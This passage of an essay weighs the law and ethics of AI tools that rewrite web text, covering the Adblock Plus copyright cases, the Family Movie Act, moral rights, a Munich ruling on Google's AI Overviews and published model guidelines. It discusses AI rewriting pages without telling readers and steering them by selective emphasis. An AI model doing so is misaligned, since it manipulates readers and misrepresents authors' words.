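Some authors would also like to opt out, perhaps with a tag like the one that marks a name as not to be translated. But it is hard to justify letting authors veto a tool that readers run in their own browsers. A veto would also be self-defeating, since the writers of manipulative text would be the first to use it. A platform that rewrites posts for everyone, however, is publishing a new version under the author's name. It should get the author's agreement, and more explicitly than through a sentence deep in the terms of service.

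### What the law says about altered pages

No court appears to have ruled on whether a browser tool may rewrite a page. The closest case is a long German dispute between the publisher Axel Springer and eyeo over Adblock Plus.

Springer first sued under competition law and lost in 2018. IPKat's *German FCJ declares AdBlock Plus legal* (2018) explains that the Federal Court of Justice ruled this way partly because users chose to install the software, so any interference with the publisher's business was only indirect. DW's *Top German court rules online ad blockers legal* also notes that users had to find and install it themselves. This reasoning would help the developer of a tool like Vigil much more than it would help a company that built rewriting into a browser and switched it on for everyone.

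According to heise online's *Copyright*, Springer then turned to copyright law. Its lawyers argued that a web page's code is a computer program, and that the document tree the browser builds from it is part of that program. German law forbids reworking a program without the owner's permission, and Springer argued that Adblock Plus does this by changing the tree.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected this argument in 2023. It held that the files Springer sends out stay as they are, and that the blocker affects only the temporary structures in the user's browser. FSFE (2025), a group that campaigns for free software, says the ruling treats ad blocking as users configuring their own browsers. The judges also saw no relevant difference between hiding adverts and hiding articles. The blocker had accidentally hidden articles in 2016 because someone put a faulty entry on one of its lists.

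On 31 July 2025, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) overturned part of that ruling in *Werbeblocker IV*. It found that the Hamburg court had not made clear which code it was treating as protected, and had contradicted itself by saying both that the blocker only influenced how the program ran and that it directly changed code. The Federal Court also could not rule out that the browser produces protected code from the page and that the blocker alters that code. It did not decide that ad blocking infringes copyright.

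The case went back to Hamburg, where the court doesn't seem to have ruled again yet. If it finds that Adblock Plus reworks a program, it will have to consider several defences. IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) lists them. One is that a publisher that puts a page online for free has implicitly agreed to users displaying it differently.

A rewriting extension edits the same document tree, so its developer has reason to follow the case. But Springer's argument doesn't fit rewriting very well. The Federal Court of Justice cites a 2024 decision of the EU's highest court, under which the law on software protects a program's code and not its functions, and the words of a news article aren't instructions to a computer. An author who wanted to stop a rewriting tool would more naturally rely on ordinary copyright in the article. German law is more permissive there, since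 it generally requires the author's permission to publish an adapted text but not to make one in private. Sending whole articles to a company's server could raise separate problems.

American law has a closer parallel in film. Platt (2009), in *The Family Movie Act and Its Effect on U.S. Copyright Law*, traces the Act to a Utah video shop that cut a nude scene from tapes of *Titanic* for customers who found it offensive. Other businesses followed, and film directors objected. Congress responded with the Family Movie Act, part of the *Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005*, which lets a household member use software to skip or mute limited parts of a film at home, as long as the software makes no permanent copy of the altered version.

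The US Family Movie Act of 2005 covers only films, but Congress had to settle much the same questions. The Act lets a household choose parts of an authorised copy of a film to make imperceptible, but its exemption specifically excludes adding anything in their place. A tool that worked on the same principle could blank out a word such as "reckless" but couldn't replace it. The Act also protects the makers of software that makes these film edits from trademark claims if the software shows a clear notice, at the start of each viewing, that the film differs from what its director or copyright owner intended.

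Authors in many countries also have moral rights, which protect their connection to a work even after they have sold it. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, an author can object to a distortion or other change that would harm their honour or reputation. This right seems to fit rewriting best, but it has gaps. The statutory version in the United States, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, covers only certain works of visual art, so a blogger can't use it. Elsewhere, an author would have to show that a politer version damaged their reputation, which is easier if the model invented a claim than if it only removed an insult. It is also unclear whether a change that only one reader sees could do that damage. A headline may be too short for copyright to protect at all.

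For platforms, the bigger legal risk may be liability for the words their software writes. Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. The overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The court treated the text as Google's own content rather than a list of other people's content, and held Google directly liable for it. Google has challenged the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), so it may not last.

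Google says that the AI headlines in Discover are its own overviews and not rewrites of the publishers' headlines. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of misquotation, but under the Munich court's approach it would also make Google responsible for what the headlines say.

Publishers have done worse when they relied on the idea of a bargain. Jessie Willms, who co-writes a newsletter with Blackley on search for newsrooms, described the old arrangement to CJR as content in exchange for visibility. Penske, the media company that owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews, and a court dismissed the case. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*, explains that Penske couldn't show that Google had ever formally agreed to provide traffic in return for content.

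### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and these matter for any browser tool that uses one of the models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to respect their ability to reason for themselves. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Rewriting a page without telling the reader is hard to reconcile with that rule. On fidelity to the original text, Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants an essay to flow better and probably doesn't want Claude to change its substance.

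The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred a model from steering users towards the model's own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. It also allowed a model to translate or paraphrase sensitive text that a user had supplied, because the user already had access to it. That reasoning fits a browser tool poorly, because the software supplies the text and the reader may never see the original.

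Both documents are mostly about how a model treats the people it works for. In a browser tool, the instructions come from the extension's developer, and neither the reader nor the blogger takes part in the exchange. A model that is given one sentence and asked for a neutral version can't tell whether the tool will mark the change or hide it. Even a model that follows its guidelines perfectly can therefore be used in a tool that deceives people, so the developer must be responsible for telling the reader about the change.

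### Where the positions meet

People who start from the reader's autonomy, the author's words or the quality of public debate could probably all accept a rewriting tool under these conditions:

- The reader chose it, or someone properly responsible for the reader did.
- Every changed sentence carries a visible mark.
- The original is one click away.
- Nobody else receives the model's words as the author's.

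Vigil's ordinary mode meets all four as long as the reader doesn't copy a rewritten sentence into an email. Google's Search test met only one, in that readers could click through to the article and see its real headline.

They would still disagree about defaults. A platform could soften every post, mark each change and offer an undo button. A defender of autonomy would say the platform should have asked first. Someone persuaded by Ahlstrom-Vij would reply that the readers who most need help would have said no. That person would still want far better evidence that the rewrites help before going ahead. A post's author would object to both the default and the delay in asking, since most readers would only ever see the softened version.

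The dispute over secrecy is narrower, because almost no one except researchers and the parents of small children has a good case for rewriting text without telling the reader. Whether authors should be able to veto rewriting is probably the hardest question to settle. A veto would protect a careful writer's text from a model that rewrites it badly, but it would also let a skilled manipulator insist that everyone read the manipulation exactly as written.
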